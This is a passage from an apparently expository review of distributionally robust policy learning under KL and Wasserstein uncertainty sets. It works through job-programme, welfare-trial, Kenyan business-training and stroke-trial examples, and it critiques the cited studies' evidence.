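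A reversal also requires a restricted class of policies. If the class contains the policy that picks the best action in every context, that policy also has the highest floored mean in every context, so it remains a robust choice. It may not be the only one, because two actions tie in any context where their floored means both equal the floor, even if one is much better in the trial.

Adjaho and Christensen's average budget behaves better here. In their set, the floor applies to the policy value as a whole:

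$$\inf_Q V(\pi;Q)=\max\{V(\pi;P)-\varepsilon,\ y_{\min}\}.$$

When one group reaches zero, nature uses the rest of its budget on the other group, so the full budget is used unless everyone reaches zero first. For a population with the 50/50 mix and ε = 11, admitting everyone has a robust value of 4 and admitting no one has a robust value of 3, so their original order is unchanged. Two policies can tie at y_min, but their order can't reverse. Robust regret is therefore at most ordinary regret, because the floor can only shrink the gap between two policies.

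The radius at which the floor binds depends on the outcome. For a binary outcome and δ = 0.1, it binds in any context where the success rate is below 10%. For earnings, it binds only if δ exceeds the mean earnings of some group. Such a radius would be extreme for most workers but not for people who rarely work, like those in Kido's empirical study.

### Adding unknown covariate shift

If the government doesn't know the mix of contexts in the target either, Kido gives the contexts a budget of their own, in an f-divergence:

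$$D_f(Q_X\|P_X)\le\delta_X,\qquad W_1\big(Q_{Y(0),Y(1)\mid X=x},\,P_{Y(0),Y(1)\mid X=x}\big)\le\delta_Y\ \text{ for every }x.$$

This has the same structure as the two KL budgets of Mu and colleagues, with dollars in place of KL divergence for the outcomes. The same two-step solution applies, and the inner step now has the closed form v(x, a) = max{μ_a(x) − δ_Y, y_min}. With KL divergence for the contexts, the result is

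$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-v(X,\pi(X))/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\,\delta_X\Big\}.$$

If the floor doesn't bind, each exponential contains the same factor e^{δ_Y/λ}, which comes out of the expectation and becomes −δ_Y after the logarithm. The robust value is therefore the worst case under covariate shift alone, minus δ_Y. The same holds for any other f-divergence, because subtracting a constant in every context lowers the average by that constant under any distribution of contexts. So a policy that solves the robust problem for covariate shift alone also solves the combined problem.

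In the next table, δ_X = 0.223 again lets nature turn the 80/20 mix of the source into a 50/50 one.

| Policy | Source value | δ_X = 0.223 only | Adding δ_Y = 2 | Adding δ_Y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 17.4 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| Admit no one | 17.6 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 |

The context budget changes the choice from admitting no one to admitting everyone. Adding an outcome budget of 2 only lowers both guarantees by 2. The outcome budget affects the choice only when the floor binds, as it does at 11, and it then changes the choice back to admitting no one.

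When the floor binds, the methods for covariate shift can still solve the combined problem, but they need v(x, a) as input instead of the source means. As before, the ranking can't reverse at the top if the class contains the policy that picks the best action in every context.

Adjaho and Christensen point out that the methods of Mo and colleagues are therefore enough to learn robust policies in this setting. Mo and colleagues maximise a different quantity, the gain over doing the opposite for everyone, but its worst case also falls by δ_Y for every policy, because nature can lower the gap between the chosen action and the other one by δ_Y in every context.

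This convenient formulation limits the shifts it covers. Outcomes move first, within each context, and contexts then move in a way that depends only on means. The formulation therefore excludes shifts that move the individuals who gain most from the programme to a context where the policy wouldn't admit them. A single Wasserstein ball in which contexts and outcomes move together includes such shifts, so variation in treatment effects among people with the same context matters there. The f-divergence budget for contexts also requires absolute continuity, so it gives no protection against kinds of people who were absent from the trial.

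### Learning the policy from data

When the target's contexts are known, the closed form leads directly to an estimator. The analyst has logged records from the source and a sample of n_t contexts from the target. The first step is to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from context and action, by any method, using the source records. The second is to predict the outcome of each action for each target context, subtract δ, and replace anything below y_min with y_min. The estimated robust value of a policy is the average of these numbers over the target sample:

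$$\widehat V(\pi)=\frac1{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\max\{\hat\mu_{\pi(X_j)}(X_j)-\delta,\ y_{\min}\}.$$

The learned policy maximises this average over the allowed class. Because each person has one fixed score per action, ordinary decision-tree software can fit the policy. Unlike reweighting, this approach doesn't need the ratio q(x)/p(x). The hard part is instead the regression, which has to predict well for kinds of people who may be common in the target but rare in the source.

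Kido proves that the robust regret shrinks at the rate

$$O_p\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}}+r_{n_s}\right),$$

where n_s is the number of source records and r is the root-mean-square error of the regression. The first term comes from having only a sample of the target's contexts, and the second from not knowing the source's mean responses. Subtracting δ and applying the floor never magnifies an error in the prediction, so that error enters at most one for one.

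The second term usually dominates for flexible regressions. With four continuous covariates and a mean response that has two derivatives, the best attainable error is of order n_s^{−1/4}, so halving it takes 16 times as many records. Doubly robust scores could improve on this when no floor binds, because the problem is then ordinary policy learning under a known covariate shift. Adjaho and Christensen's result on regret implies that any rate a method achieves for the ordinary problem also holds for the robust one.

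The constants in the bound are large, as they were for the joint KL ball. The empirical study below uses 1,127 target contexts and decision trees of depth two with 12 covariates. At 95% confidence, the first term alone is about 64(M + δ), where M is a bound on the mean outcome in any context. Robust regret for earnings cannot exceed M. Reducing the term to M + δ would require about 4.6 million target contexts, so the theorem is informative only about the rate.

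### From San Diego to Arkansas

In the 1980s, several American states ran randomised trials of programmes that required welfare recipients to take part in employment support to receive full benefits. Kido learns a policy from the San Diego trial, with 3,211 participants, and evaluates it in Arkansas, with 1,127. Both trials assigned about half of their participants to the programme. The outcome is earnings over the following two years. Learning uses the contexts of the Arkansas participants but not their outcomes, which serve only to score the learned policies. The policies are trees of depth two and may not use sex or race.

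Both kinds of shift seem to be large. In Arkansas 54% of participants had a child under six, against 10% in San Diego, partly because the Arkansas programme accepted parents of younger children. The Arkansas participants had also earned less than half as much as those in San Diego in the year before the trial. The programmes differed too, since San Diego offered skills training on top of help with finding work and unpaid work experience. The San Diego programme raised two-year earnings by about $960 on average and the Arkansas programme by about $420, although the difference between these effects isn't statistically significant.

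To separate differences in responses from differences in the mix of people, Kido fits a random forest to each trial and compares the two forests' predictions for the same Arkansas contexts. The mean gap is $1,640 without the programme and $2,080 with it, and the largest gaps are about $9,500. Part of these gaps is estimation error, which affects the largest ones most.

δ is in the same units as the outcomes, thousands of dollars. An earlier version of Kido's paper tries δ = 0, 1, …, 10, so the largest radius allows mean earnings to fall by $10,000. Average two-year earnings in San Diego were only $4,910 with the programme and $3,950 without it, so the floor matters in this study. Without the floor, the robust method would choose the same policy as the naive one at every radius, so every difference between them comes from people whose predicted earnings are below δ.

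The highlighted result, at δ = 9, is a policy that treats about 90% of people and has an estimated value of roughly $1,800 in Arkansas, higher than the naive policy's. At that radius, anyone with predicted earnings below $9,000 under both actions, which is probably most of the Arkansas sample, scores zero either way. The tree is then fitted to the few people with very high predictions, and everyone else gets the action that suits those few in the same branch. It's hard to see why a policy chosen this way should be robust to a change in responses. Its good result in Arkansas may be due more to the large share of people it happens to treat than to robustness.

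A radius of 9 has some theoretical support. Kido notes that the ideal δ is the largest Wasserstein distance between source and target over all contexts, and a $9,500 gap in means implies a distance at least that large. But covering the most extreme context leaves a guarantee of zero for almost everyone else. An average budget would need to be far smaller. For the policy of treating everyone, a radius of about 2.1 covers the estimated mean gap.

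The evidence for a gain is also weak. Only one radius gives a statistically significant improvement over the naive policy, and Kido finds it by comparing many radii on the Arkansas outcomes. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance is lower here because policies at neighbouring radii are similar, but it's still above 5%. A government in Arkansas couldn't have made this comparison, which requires the outcomes that the method is meant to do without.

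A simpler benchmark, available in the same data, is to admit everyone. Participants assigned to the Arkansas programme earned $2,070 on average and the others earned $1,650, so admitting everyone has an estimated value of $2,070, about $270 more than the policy learned at δ = 9. That policy leaves out 10% of people, and for both estimates to be exactly right, those people would have to gain about $2,700 each from the programme, over six times the average effect. At least part of the gap is more likely due to sampling noise or a difference in how the two values are estimated. Even so, the study provides no evidence that the robust tree does better in Arkansas than admitting everyone.

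## A Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution

Kido's two budgets leave out shifts in which people carry their own responses into a different context. Adjaho and Christensen cover such shifts with a single order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the joint distribution of X, Y(0) and Y(1). The cost of turning one person into another adds up all the differences between them:

$$d\big((x,y_0,y_1),(\tilde x,\tilde y_0,\tilde y_1)\big)=|y_0-\tilde y_0|+|y_1-\tilde y_1|+\|x-\tilde x\|.$$

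The target may contain contexts and earnings that never occurred in the trial, as long as the average cost of the moves is at most ε.

### Lowering outcomes or crossing the boundary

As before, we add a penalty of λ per unit of distance. For a person with values (x, y₀, y₁), the worst-case new values minimise the outcome under the policy plus λ times their distance from (x, y₀, y₁).

As in the dual for outcomes alone, changing outcomes gains nature nothing when λ is at least one, and without a floor under outcomes, lower prices give no useful bound. Only the choice of a new context x̃ remains. The policy either treats people at x̃ or it doesn't, so nature needs to consider just two candidates, the nearest context without treatment and the nearest one with it. Call the distances to them h₀(x) and h₁(x). One of the two is always zero, because the person already stands on one side of the boundary.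 The lowest total for this person is the smaller of y₀ + λh₀(x) and y₁ + λh₁(x). Averaging over the source, subtracting λε and choosing the best price gives the robust value:

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge1}\Big\{\mathbb E_P\big[\min\{Y(0)+\lambda h_0(X),\;Y(1)+\lambda h_1(X)\}\big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

If outcomes have a lowest possible value, the robust value is the larger of this expression and that floor.

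In the formula, an adversary with a limited budget can move people across the policy's treatment boundary or lower their outcomes. Let Δ = Y(1) − Y(0) be an individual's treatment effect. If a treated person benefits from treatment, moving them across the boundary uses h₀ of distance and lowers the policy value by Δ, a loss of Δ/h₀ per unit of budget. For an untreated person whom treatment would harm, the ratio is −Δ/h₁. Lowering outcomes always reduces the value by one unit per unit of budget. The adversary therefore moves the people with the highest ratios first and, once no ratio above one is left, uses any remaining budget to lower outcomes. The best λ is the ratio of the last person worth moving. If no ratio exceeds one, the robust value is the source value minus ε, just as when only outcomes may shift.

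For a linear rule, which treats when β₀ + x′β₁ ≥ 0, the two distances under the Euclidean norm are

$$h_0(x)=\frac{(\beta_0+x'\beta_1)_+}{\|\beta_1\|},\qquad h_1(x)=\frac{(\beta_0+x'\beta_1)_-}{\|\beta_1\|},$$

where the subscripts + and − pick out the size of the positive and negative parts. A decision tree divides the contexts into boxes, and the distance is the one to the nearest box with the other decision.

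In the job programme, let X be months out of work, 3 for the recently unemployed and 18 for the long-term unemployed. Suppose moving X by one month counts as much as moving earnings by 50 dollars, or 0.05 in thousands. Under a rule that admits people from 12 months on, the long-term unemployed are 0.3 from the boundary and gain 3 from the programme, so the ratio of gain to distance is 10. The recently unemployed are 0.45 from the boundary and would lose 1, a ratio of 2.2 for the loss. Moving all the long-term unemployed to the boundary takes only 0.06 from the budget, because they make up a fifth of the population.

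| Policy | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit from 12 months | 18.2 | 17.51 | 17.29 |
| Admit from 6.75 months | 18.2 | 17.67 | 17.13 |
| Admit everyone | 17.4 | 17.30 | 17.20 |
| Admit no one | 17.6 | 17.50 | 17.40 |

With either cut-off, the same people in the source receive treatment, so the two cut-offs have the same value there. At ε = 0.1 the lower one is better, because it puts more distance between the boundary and the people with the most to lose. With a cut-off of 6.75 months, the ratios of the two groups are both 5.3. By ε = 0.2, treating no one is better than using any cut-off.

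Policies that treat everyone or no one have no treatment boundary for covariates to cross, so they lose exactly ε, while every other policy loses at least ε. Enlarging the radius can therefore make a uniform policy overtake a targeted one, but it cannot make a targeted policy overtake a uniform one.

### Two populations with equal value

Adjaho and Christensen illustrate the role of the boundary with two populations, each made up of twelve groups of equal size. Everyone has an outcome of zero without treatment, and the treatment has the same effect on everyone in a group. There are two covariates, and in both populations the best rule treats people when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The following layout reproduces the numbers they report: on each side of the boundary, three groups lie at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3.

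| Population | Treated, distance 1 | Treated, farther away | Untreated, distance 1 | Untreated, farther away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | +5 | −1 | −4 |
| b | +5 | +1 | −4 | −1 |

The same effects occur in both populations, but in b the large ones are next to the boundary. The best rule has a source value of 1.5 in both populations. Treating everyone yields 0.25 and treating no one yields zero. The robust values follow from the ratios.

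| Policy | a, ε = 0.25 | a, ε = 0.5 | b, ε = 0.25 | b, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-optimal rule | 0.875 | 0.333 | 0.250 | −0.750 |
| Best robust linear rule | 0.938 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.250 |
| Treat everyone | 0.000 | −0.250 | 0.000 | −0.250 |
| Treat no one | −0.250 | −0.500 | −0.250 | −0.500 |

For small radii, the source-optimal rule loses 2.5 units of value per unit of radius in population a and 5 in population b. It stays close to the best robust rule in a, but in b treating everyone does better once ε exceeds 1/3.

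The best robust rule for b treats when x₁ + x₂ ≥ −0.157. It moves the boundary towards the people whom treatment harms, because they would lose 4 by crossing it, while the people on the other side would lose 5. For ε ≥ 5/14, it treats everyone. In a, the cut-off starts at −0.314 and is −0.471 for radii between 2/3 and 1. The two populations have the same source value and the same list of treatment effects, but they differ in how those effects vary with distance from the boundary.

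### People keep their outcomes when they move

When nature moves a long-term unemployed person from 18 months to just under 12, that person still earns 8 without the programme and 11 with it. If the trial also included people who had been unemployed for just under 12 months and gained nothing, the average effect in that context would become positive. A move in X therefore also changes the distribution of outcomes given X, so this ball, like the joint KL ball, doesn't separate covariate shift from concept shift.

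Such moves are plausible when contexts are recorded differently in the two populations. One state may count short temporary jobs as employment and the other may not, so the same person, with the same prospects, would have fewer recorded months out of work in the first state. Such moves are also plausible when people adjust what they report to qualify.

By contrast, the ball needs a large radius to include an ordinary covariate shift. Changing the mix from 80/20 to 50/50 with responses unchanged means turning 30% of the population from recently unemployed people, who earn 20 and 19, into long-term unemployed people, who earn 8 and 11. Each of them moves a distance of 0.75 in X and another 20 in the two outcomes. Averaged over the whole population, this puts the target 6.2 thousand dollars from the source. At that radius, the 12-month rule has a robust value of 11.0, although it would yield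 15.5 in that target. A divergence budget for contexts is much better suited to an analyst who mainly expects a different mix of people.

### Different effects among people with the same context

The usual policy value depends only on average effects in each context. The robust value depends on individual effects, because nature can choose whom to move. Subtracting Y(0) inside the minimum puts the formula in terms of Δ:

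$$\mathbb E_P[Y(0)]+\sup_{\lambda\ge1}\Big\{\mathbb E_P\big[\min\{\Delta+\lambda h_1(X),\;\lambda h_0(X)\}\big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The minimum is a concave function of Δ. Spreading the effects out around the same average can therefore only lower the robust value.

Suppose that half of the long-term unemployed earn 5 without the programme and half earn 11, while with the programme half earn 8 and half earn 14. The averages are still 8 and 11. The programme may raise everyone's earnings by 3, or it may raise earnings from 5 to 14 for one half and lower them from 11 to 8 for the other. In the second case, nature moves only the people who gain 9 and leaves those who lose 3 in the programme. At ε = 0.1, the robust value of the 12-month rule is 17.51 in the first case and 17.14 in the second. Admitting no one yields 17.50 in both cases, so it ranks second if everyone gains 3 and first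 if half of them lose 3.

Both cases would produce identical trial data, since no trial shows both outcomes for the same person.

Adjaho and Christensen also spread the effects in population a by adding σ to each person's treated outcome or subtracting it, with equal probability. This leaves every average effect unchanged. With σ = 3 and ε = 0.5, however, the source-optimal rule in the layout above has a robust value of −0.458 instead of 0.333, which is worse than treating everyone.

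### Bounds from matched and reversed ranks

The data bound the robust value but don't determine it. The upper bound is reached when people in each context have the same earnings rank with and without the programme, which makes individual effects as similar as the two distributions allow. The lower bound is reached when the ranks are reversed, which spreads the effects as widely as possible. The two cases in the example are exactly these pairings, and they give an upper bound of 17.51 and a lower bound of 17.14.

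To estimate them, the analyst first fits the distribution of each outcome given context. Consider a participant whose earnings put them at the 30th percentile of participants with the same context. Under matched ranks, the analyst fills in the 30th percentile of non-participants as this person's missing outcome. Under reversed ranks it is the 70th. Each person i then has an imputed effect Δ̂ᵢ, and for a given policy the analyst solves

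$$\max_{\lambda,\,t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i-\lambda\varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda\ge1,\quad t_i\le\hat\Delta_i+\lambda h_1(X_i),\quad t_i\le\lambda h_0(X_i).$$

At the optimum, each tᵢ equals the lower of its two limits, which reproduces the minimum in the formula. The objective and the constraints are linear in λ and t, so standard linear-programming software finds the worst case even for large samples. Adding the average untreated outcome completes the estimate.

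Searching over policies is harder, because the optimal value of a linear programme can have kinks and several local optima as a function of the policy. Adjaho and Christensen recommend a grid search, and in their own examples they refine its result with a gradient-free optimiser. This approach suits policies with few parameters.

The robust regret of the learned policy shrinks at the slowest of three rates: the average error of the imputed effects, the error of the estimated mean outcome without treatment, and √(v/n), where v measures the complexity of the policy class. The first is usually the slowest because it requires estimating entire outcome distributions, not just means. Adjaho and Christensen conjecture that a doubly robust construction could reduce this error, but the effect enters the criterion through a minimum, which isn't smooth. These rates apply to the bound the analyst chose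 to maximise, so if the true pairing of outcomes lies between the extremes, more data doesn't bring the policy closer to the best one for the true source.

An extra assumption can replace the bounds with a single number. The simplest is that everyone with the same context has the same effect; an ordinary estimate of the CATE then replaces Δ̂. Another is that the two potential outcomes are independent given X and another observed variable. The two fitted outcome distributions then determine how often the minimum falls below any given level.

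Adjaho and Christensen define a second ball, which contains distributions of contexts, average effects and average untreated outcomes. The resulting formula is the same as the one above, except that the CATE replaces Δ, and it requires no assumption about pairing. But it no longer protects against shifts that, among people with the same recorded context, select those who gain most.

### Putting contexts and outcomes on one scale

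The cost adds months to dollars, so the analyst must decide how many dollars a month is worth. When the covariates have the same units and a similar scale as the outcome, Adjaho and Christensen recommend the plain Euclidean norm. For other cases they propose

$$\|x-\tilde x\|=\sqrt{(x-\tilde x)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\tilde x)},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y(0))}.$$

With one covariate, this makes a shift of one standard deviation in X count as much as a shift of one standard deviation in the untreated outcome. Switching from months to years, or making any other invertible linear change to the covariates, doesn't change the distances. For a linear rule, the distance to the boundary is the number of standard deviations between a person's score and the cut-off, times the standard deviation of Y(0).

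This choice can matter as much as the radius. In the job programme, months out of work have a standard deviation of 6, and untreated earnings have one of 4.8 thousand dollars if everyone earns their group's mean. The recommended norm therefore treats one month as equivalent to 800 dollars, sixteen times the figure used above. A long-term unemployed person is then 4.8 from a 12-month boundary and loses only 3 by crossing it, so nature does more damage per unit of budget by lowering outcomes. Any cut-off between 4.25 and 14.25 months loses exactly ε, and these policies rank against the uniform ones as they do in the source. By contrast, at 50 dollars a month, the robust choice at ε = 0.2 was to cancel the programme.

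Under this norm, moving a person across the boundary is worthwhile only if their own effect, in standard deviations of the untreated outcome, exceeds their distance from the boundary, in standard deviations of the score. Average effects are rarely that large except very near the boundary, but individual effects can be. In the reversed-rank case above, the people who gain 9 are again worth moving. Much of the difference between the robust and the ordinary criterion may therefore depend on individual variation in the effect, which the trial can't identify.

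### Business training in Kenya

Adjaho and Christensen apply the method to a randomised trial of Gender and Enterprise Together, a training programme for women who run small firms in rural Kenya. It teaches standard business skills, such as record keeping and pricing, and ways to deal with constraints that women face, such as the division of household and business tasks. The experimenters randomised markets, then invited firms within the selected markets at random, conditional on their weekly profits before the programme. David McKenzie and Susana Puerto, who published the trial in 2021, followed the firms for four years, long enough for conditions to change.

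The analysis covers 2,009 firms in the selected markets, of which 1,096 were invited to training. The outcome is profit one year after training. The invitation raised profit by an average of about 157 Kenyan shillings (KSh), or about 11% of the average profit of uninvited firms. The policies are trees of depth two that use only earlier profits, so each policy assigns training to firms whose earlier profits lie in a certain interval. Contexts and outcomes are both profits in shillings, so the Euclidean norm needs no rescaling.

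The source-optimal policy trains the 98% of firms with earlier profits between 40 and 3,034 KSh. Its robust value falls quickly, and under matched ranks and a radius of 25 KSh it is more than 100 KSh below the policy's source value, whereas the value of training everyone falls by 25 KSh. The upper cut-off lies just above a large cluster of firms that benefit on average but whose imputed effects vary widely. The worst-case shift moves the firms with the largest gains above the cut-off, so the policy no longer trains them.

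At radii of 0.1 and 0.5 KSh, the robust policy raises the upper cut-off to 3,299 and 3,246 KSh respectively and drops the lower one. At radii of 1 KSh or more, it trains everyone. Adjaho and Christensen think a radius of around 50 KSh is reasonable for a policy that starts four years later. Up to a radius of about 70 KSh, or 45% of the average effect, the source-optimal policy still has a positive robust gain over training no one.

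Reversing the ranks raises the standard deviation of the imputed effects from 707 to 3,225 KSh, and training everyone is then best from 0.5 KSh on. This calculation is hardly needed for the main conclusion. Training everyone has the same robust value however the outcomes are paired, because that value depends only on the average outcome with training. Matched ranks give every targeted policy its highest robust value, so if training everyone is best under matched ranks, it is best under any pairing, apart from estimation error.

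Estimation error may, however, favour the uniform policy. Noise in the imputed effects resembles extra variation between firms, which lowers the robust value of targeted policies because the criterion is concave, while noise that averages out doesn't affect the value of training everyone. A change of policy at 1 KSh, less than a thousandth of average profits, also seems too sensitive to reflect a realistic threat, since the adversary would have to identify the firms near the cut-off that gain the most and shift only those slightly. The choice between the two policies also matters little here, because they differ for only 2% of firms and the analysis ignores the cost of training. (Subtracting a cost per firm from the treated outcome would include it.) The application calculates worst cases around one sample and doesn't test the policies in a second population, so it provides no evidence on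 how well they transfer.

### Wasserstein balls for contexts and outcomes separately

Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, also use Wasserstein distance for both shifts, but with two balls. One limits how far the distribution of contexts may move. The other limits the distribution of outcomes for each context and action. Both use squared distance as the cost of a move. Outcomes are costs in their notation, so nature tries to raise them:

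$$m(x,a)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon_c+\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\tilde\xi}\big(y_{x,a}(\tilde\xi)-\lambda(\xi-\tilde\xi)^2\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

$$V(\pi)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon_x+\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\tilde x}\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde x)\,m(\tilde x,a)-\lambda\|X-\tilde x\|^2\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here ξ is a person's outcome after the action, such as their health, and y converts it to a cost. The two lines are the inner and outer steps of Mu and colleagues' method, with Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence.

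The important difference from Adjaho and Christensen is that a person whom nature moves to x̃ takes on the cost typical of x̃. The two shifts stay separate, and a change in the mix of people adds only the distance in X to the transport distance. Turning recently unemployed people into long-term unemployed ones adds 15 months, and the difference in earnings adds nothing. The formula doesn't involve individual effects, so the trial identifies everything in it.

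The analyst does have to know the costs in every context to which nature might move someone. Shen and colleagues assume a finite, known set of contexts, each with positive probability in the source. No contexts are then missing from the source, although they motivate Wasserstein distance by its ability to handle missing contexts. Its practical advantage is that it is finite between two finite samples and can help in choosing a radius. The KL divergence between the samples is usually infinite because they rarely contain the same contexts.

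Under these assumptions, the bound on the error of the estimated robust value shrinks like 1/√n and, unlike Mu and colleagues' bound for KL, doesn't grow as the radius shrinks. It does grow with the number of contexts, |𝒳|, because one of its terms is the largest possible cost times √(|𝒳|/n). In the medical trial described below, with 9,936 distinct contexts and 4,340 training patients, this term alone would exceed the largest possible cost, so Shen and colleagues group similar contexts.

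### Making the inner search cheaper

The expensive part of the Wasserstein dual is the search, for every source context, for the worst place to move it. Shen and colleagues replace this maximum with a smooth approximation,

$$\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{\tilde x\in\mathcal X}e^{\eta\,g(\tilde x)}\Big),$$

where g(x̃) is the expression inside the supremum. The approximation is never above the true maximum and at most log|𝒳|/η below it. With 9,936 contexts, an error of at most 0.01 requires η of about 920. Smoothness lets gradient methods converge faster. In the convex case they analyse, an error of size δ takes about 1/δ steps instead of 1/δ², but every step still visits all the contexts.

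The second method removes this dependence. At each step, the algorithm draws one source context and a random sample of candidate destinations, estimates the smoothed gradient from these alone, and updates the policy and λ together. The estimate is biased because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true average, but larger samples reduce the bias. For convex problems, the total number of evaluations is of order 1/δ³, regardless of the number of contexts. For non-convex problems, which are more common, it is of order 1/δ⁶, and the algorithm is guaranteed only to find a stationary point.

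These orders hold for a fixed η. The constants in the proof grow exponentially with η, which has to increase as the required error shrinks. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the method is fast at high accuracy, though it may still work well in practice.

### The stroke trial and an outlier

The main experiment uses the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 19,435 patients. The treatment is aspirin together with heparin, and the alternative is neither drug. A patient's loss is one point for each of six complications, such as a new stroke or a bleed, plus three points for death within 14 days. Shen and colleagues create a shift by removing from the training set half of the patients who were not fully conscious, which changes only the distribution of contexts. A policy that assigns treatment by coin toss has an average loss of 0.28 per patient in training and 0.38 in testing.

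The table gives worst-case costs from the training set for this random policy and for the learned one. The KL rows use the method of Mu and colleagues.

| Method | Radius | Random policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two KL budgets | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Two KL budgets | 0.1 | 0.374 | 0.368 |
| Two KL budgets | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Smoothed Wasserstein | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Smoothed Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
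| Smoothed Wasserstein | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

Shen and colleagues stress that all the Wasserstein bounds exceed the test cost of 0.38, as a guarantee should, while the KL bounds at the two smaller radii do not. But the KL bound at radius 0.1 falls short by only 0.006, and a slightly larger bound would be valid and still much tighter than the lowest Wasserstein bound, 0.59. The radii are on different scales, so the rows don't show that one method is more reliable than the other. Shen and colleagues also don't report the learned policies' costs on the test patients, so the experiment doesn't show which method finds the better policy.

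A small artificial example makes a clearer case for Wasserstein distance. There are 51 possible contexts, evenly spaced from 0 to 10, and the cost of context x is x². The average cost in the target is 35.58. With each radius set to the exact distance between the observed sample and the target, the worst-case cost is 49.84 under KL and 43.36 under Wasserstein distance. Shen and colleagues then move the last context from 10 to 12 without changing its probability, which raises its cost from 100 to 144. The KL result increases to 53.07 and the Wasserstein result only to 43.72. The Wasserstein result rises less because moving probability to a more distant context uses up more of the radius, whereas KL divergence ignores how far apart the contexts are.

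### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use KL because of the computation the inner search requires. Leung, Huang and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025), extend the joint KL ball to continuous treatments such as drug doses. They note that alternatives such as Wasserstein distance typically lead to nested optimisation problems that are hard to analyse. *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) treats the problem of Shen and colleagues as an instance of a general class of nested problems. It also lists variants that smooth the distance with a KL penalty or with the Sinkhorn divergence, a regularised form of transport cost.

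Other recent work applies Wasserstein balls to related problems. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies robustness earlier, when choosing the sites for an experiment, so that the results carry over to a shifted population. The analyst specifies the direction of the shift, such as a steady drift in site characteristics, which rules out many implausible shifts that an unrestricted adversary could choose. *Evaluating Policy Effects under Network Interference without Network Information* (2025) considers a target population where the distribution of the number of connections per person is unknown. It uses a linear programme to bound the treatment effect over a Wasserstein ball of such distributions. In an application to Chinese rice farmers, the bounds are informative at small radii.

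## What each uncertainty set protects against

KL balls, and most other f-divergence balls, allow only shifts that reweight cases already in the source population. Wasserstein balls allow shifts that move cases to new values.

Suppose half the people in some context earn 8 thousand dollars and half earn 12. A KL ball of radius 0.1 allows the share earning 8 to rise to 72%, which lowers the mean from 10 to 9.12. The mean can't fall below 8 at any radius, because nobody in the source earned less. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.88 also gives a worst-case mean of 9.12, for instance by cutting everyone's earnings by 0.88. A Wasserstein ball of radius 5 gives a worst-case mean of 5.

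Which operation is plausible depends on why the populations differ. If the high earners were more motivated, and the adopting state has fewer motivated people, the target is a reweighting of the source, even though the trial never recorded motivation. If wages are lower in the adopting state, everyone's earnings move down, perhaps to levels nobody had in the trial. Adjaho and Christensen point out that an analyst who can commit to one mechanism, such as biased recruitment into the trial, can tailor the set to it and get sharper results.

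### The distance-to-school table

The earlier example of distance from school comes from Adjaho and Christensen's comparison of the two measures. In their example, a programme pays families to keep their children in school. At every distance, all the children would score 50 without the payment, while with it half would score 80 and the rest would still score 50. The countries differ only in where families live.

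| Distance | Source P | Target Q | Target Q′ | Alternative source P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 10% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 miles | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 10 miles | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |

P and Q are middle-income countries, and Q′ is a low-income country. Q and Q′ have the same KL divergence from P, 0.8 log 8 + 0.1 log(1/8) ≈ 1.456, because in each, one group grows from 10% to 80% and another shrinks from 80% to 10%. Their Wasserstein distances from P are 0.70 and 5.60, because 70% of families change groups, moving one mile for Q and eight for Q′.

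If the trial took place in P′, where nobody lives 10 miles from school, the KL divergences of P, Q and Q′ from P′ are all infinite. No KL ball around P′ contains P, although P differs from P′ in only a tenth of its families. The Wasserstein distances from P′ are finite, at 0.90 to P, 1.40 to Q and 6.50 to Q′. A KL ball around P can contain P′, because an analyst who starts from P can reach P′ by giving the remote families a weight of zero, at a divergence of 0.139.

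### Distance is not harm

A target that is farther away in miles isn't necessarily worse for a policy. In the table, the payment raises the average score by 15 points at every distance, so a policy's value is 50 plus 15 times the share of families it pays. Suppose a policy pays every family at least 2 miles from school. It reaches 90% of families in both P and the remote country Q′, so its value is 63.5 in each. In the nearby country Q it reaches only 20%, and its value drops to 53. A policy that pays families at most 2 miles from school loses value only in Q′.

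An illustration by Shen and colleagues has the same feature. It shows two target distributions of a patient risk index, both at a KL divergence of 0.21 from the source. Their Wasserstein distances from the source are 2.07 and 1.42, but the target at 2.07 is easier because it has fewer high-risk patients than the source. Neither measure depends on the policy, which enters only in the search for the worst-case distribution in the ball.

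Ignoring geometry can also be an advantage, because many contexts have no natural distance. Suppose X is a person's occupation, with clerks coded as 1, nurses as 2 and welders as 3. A Wasserstein distance based on these codes would put a clerk twice as far from a welder as from a nurse, and renumbering the occupations would change the robust policy. KL divergence stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a distance without evidence from the data. Placing all occupations at the same distance from one another would also remove the dependence on the codes, but the Wasserstein distance would then be a multiple of total variation, which ignores geometry too.

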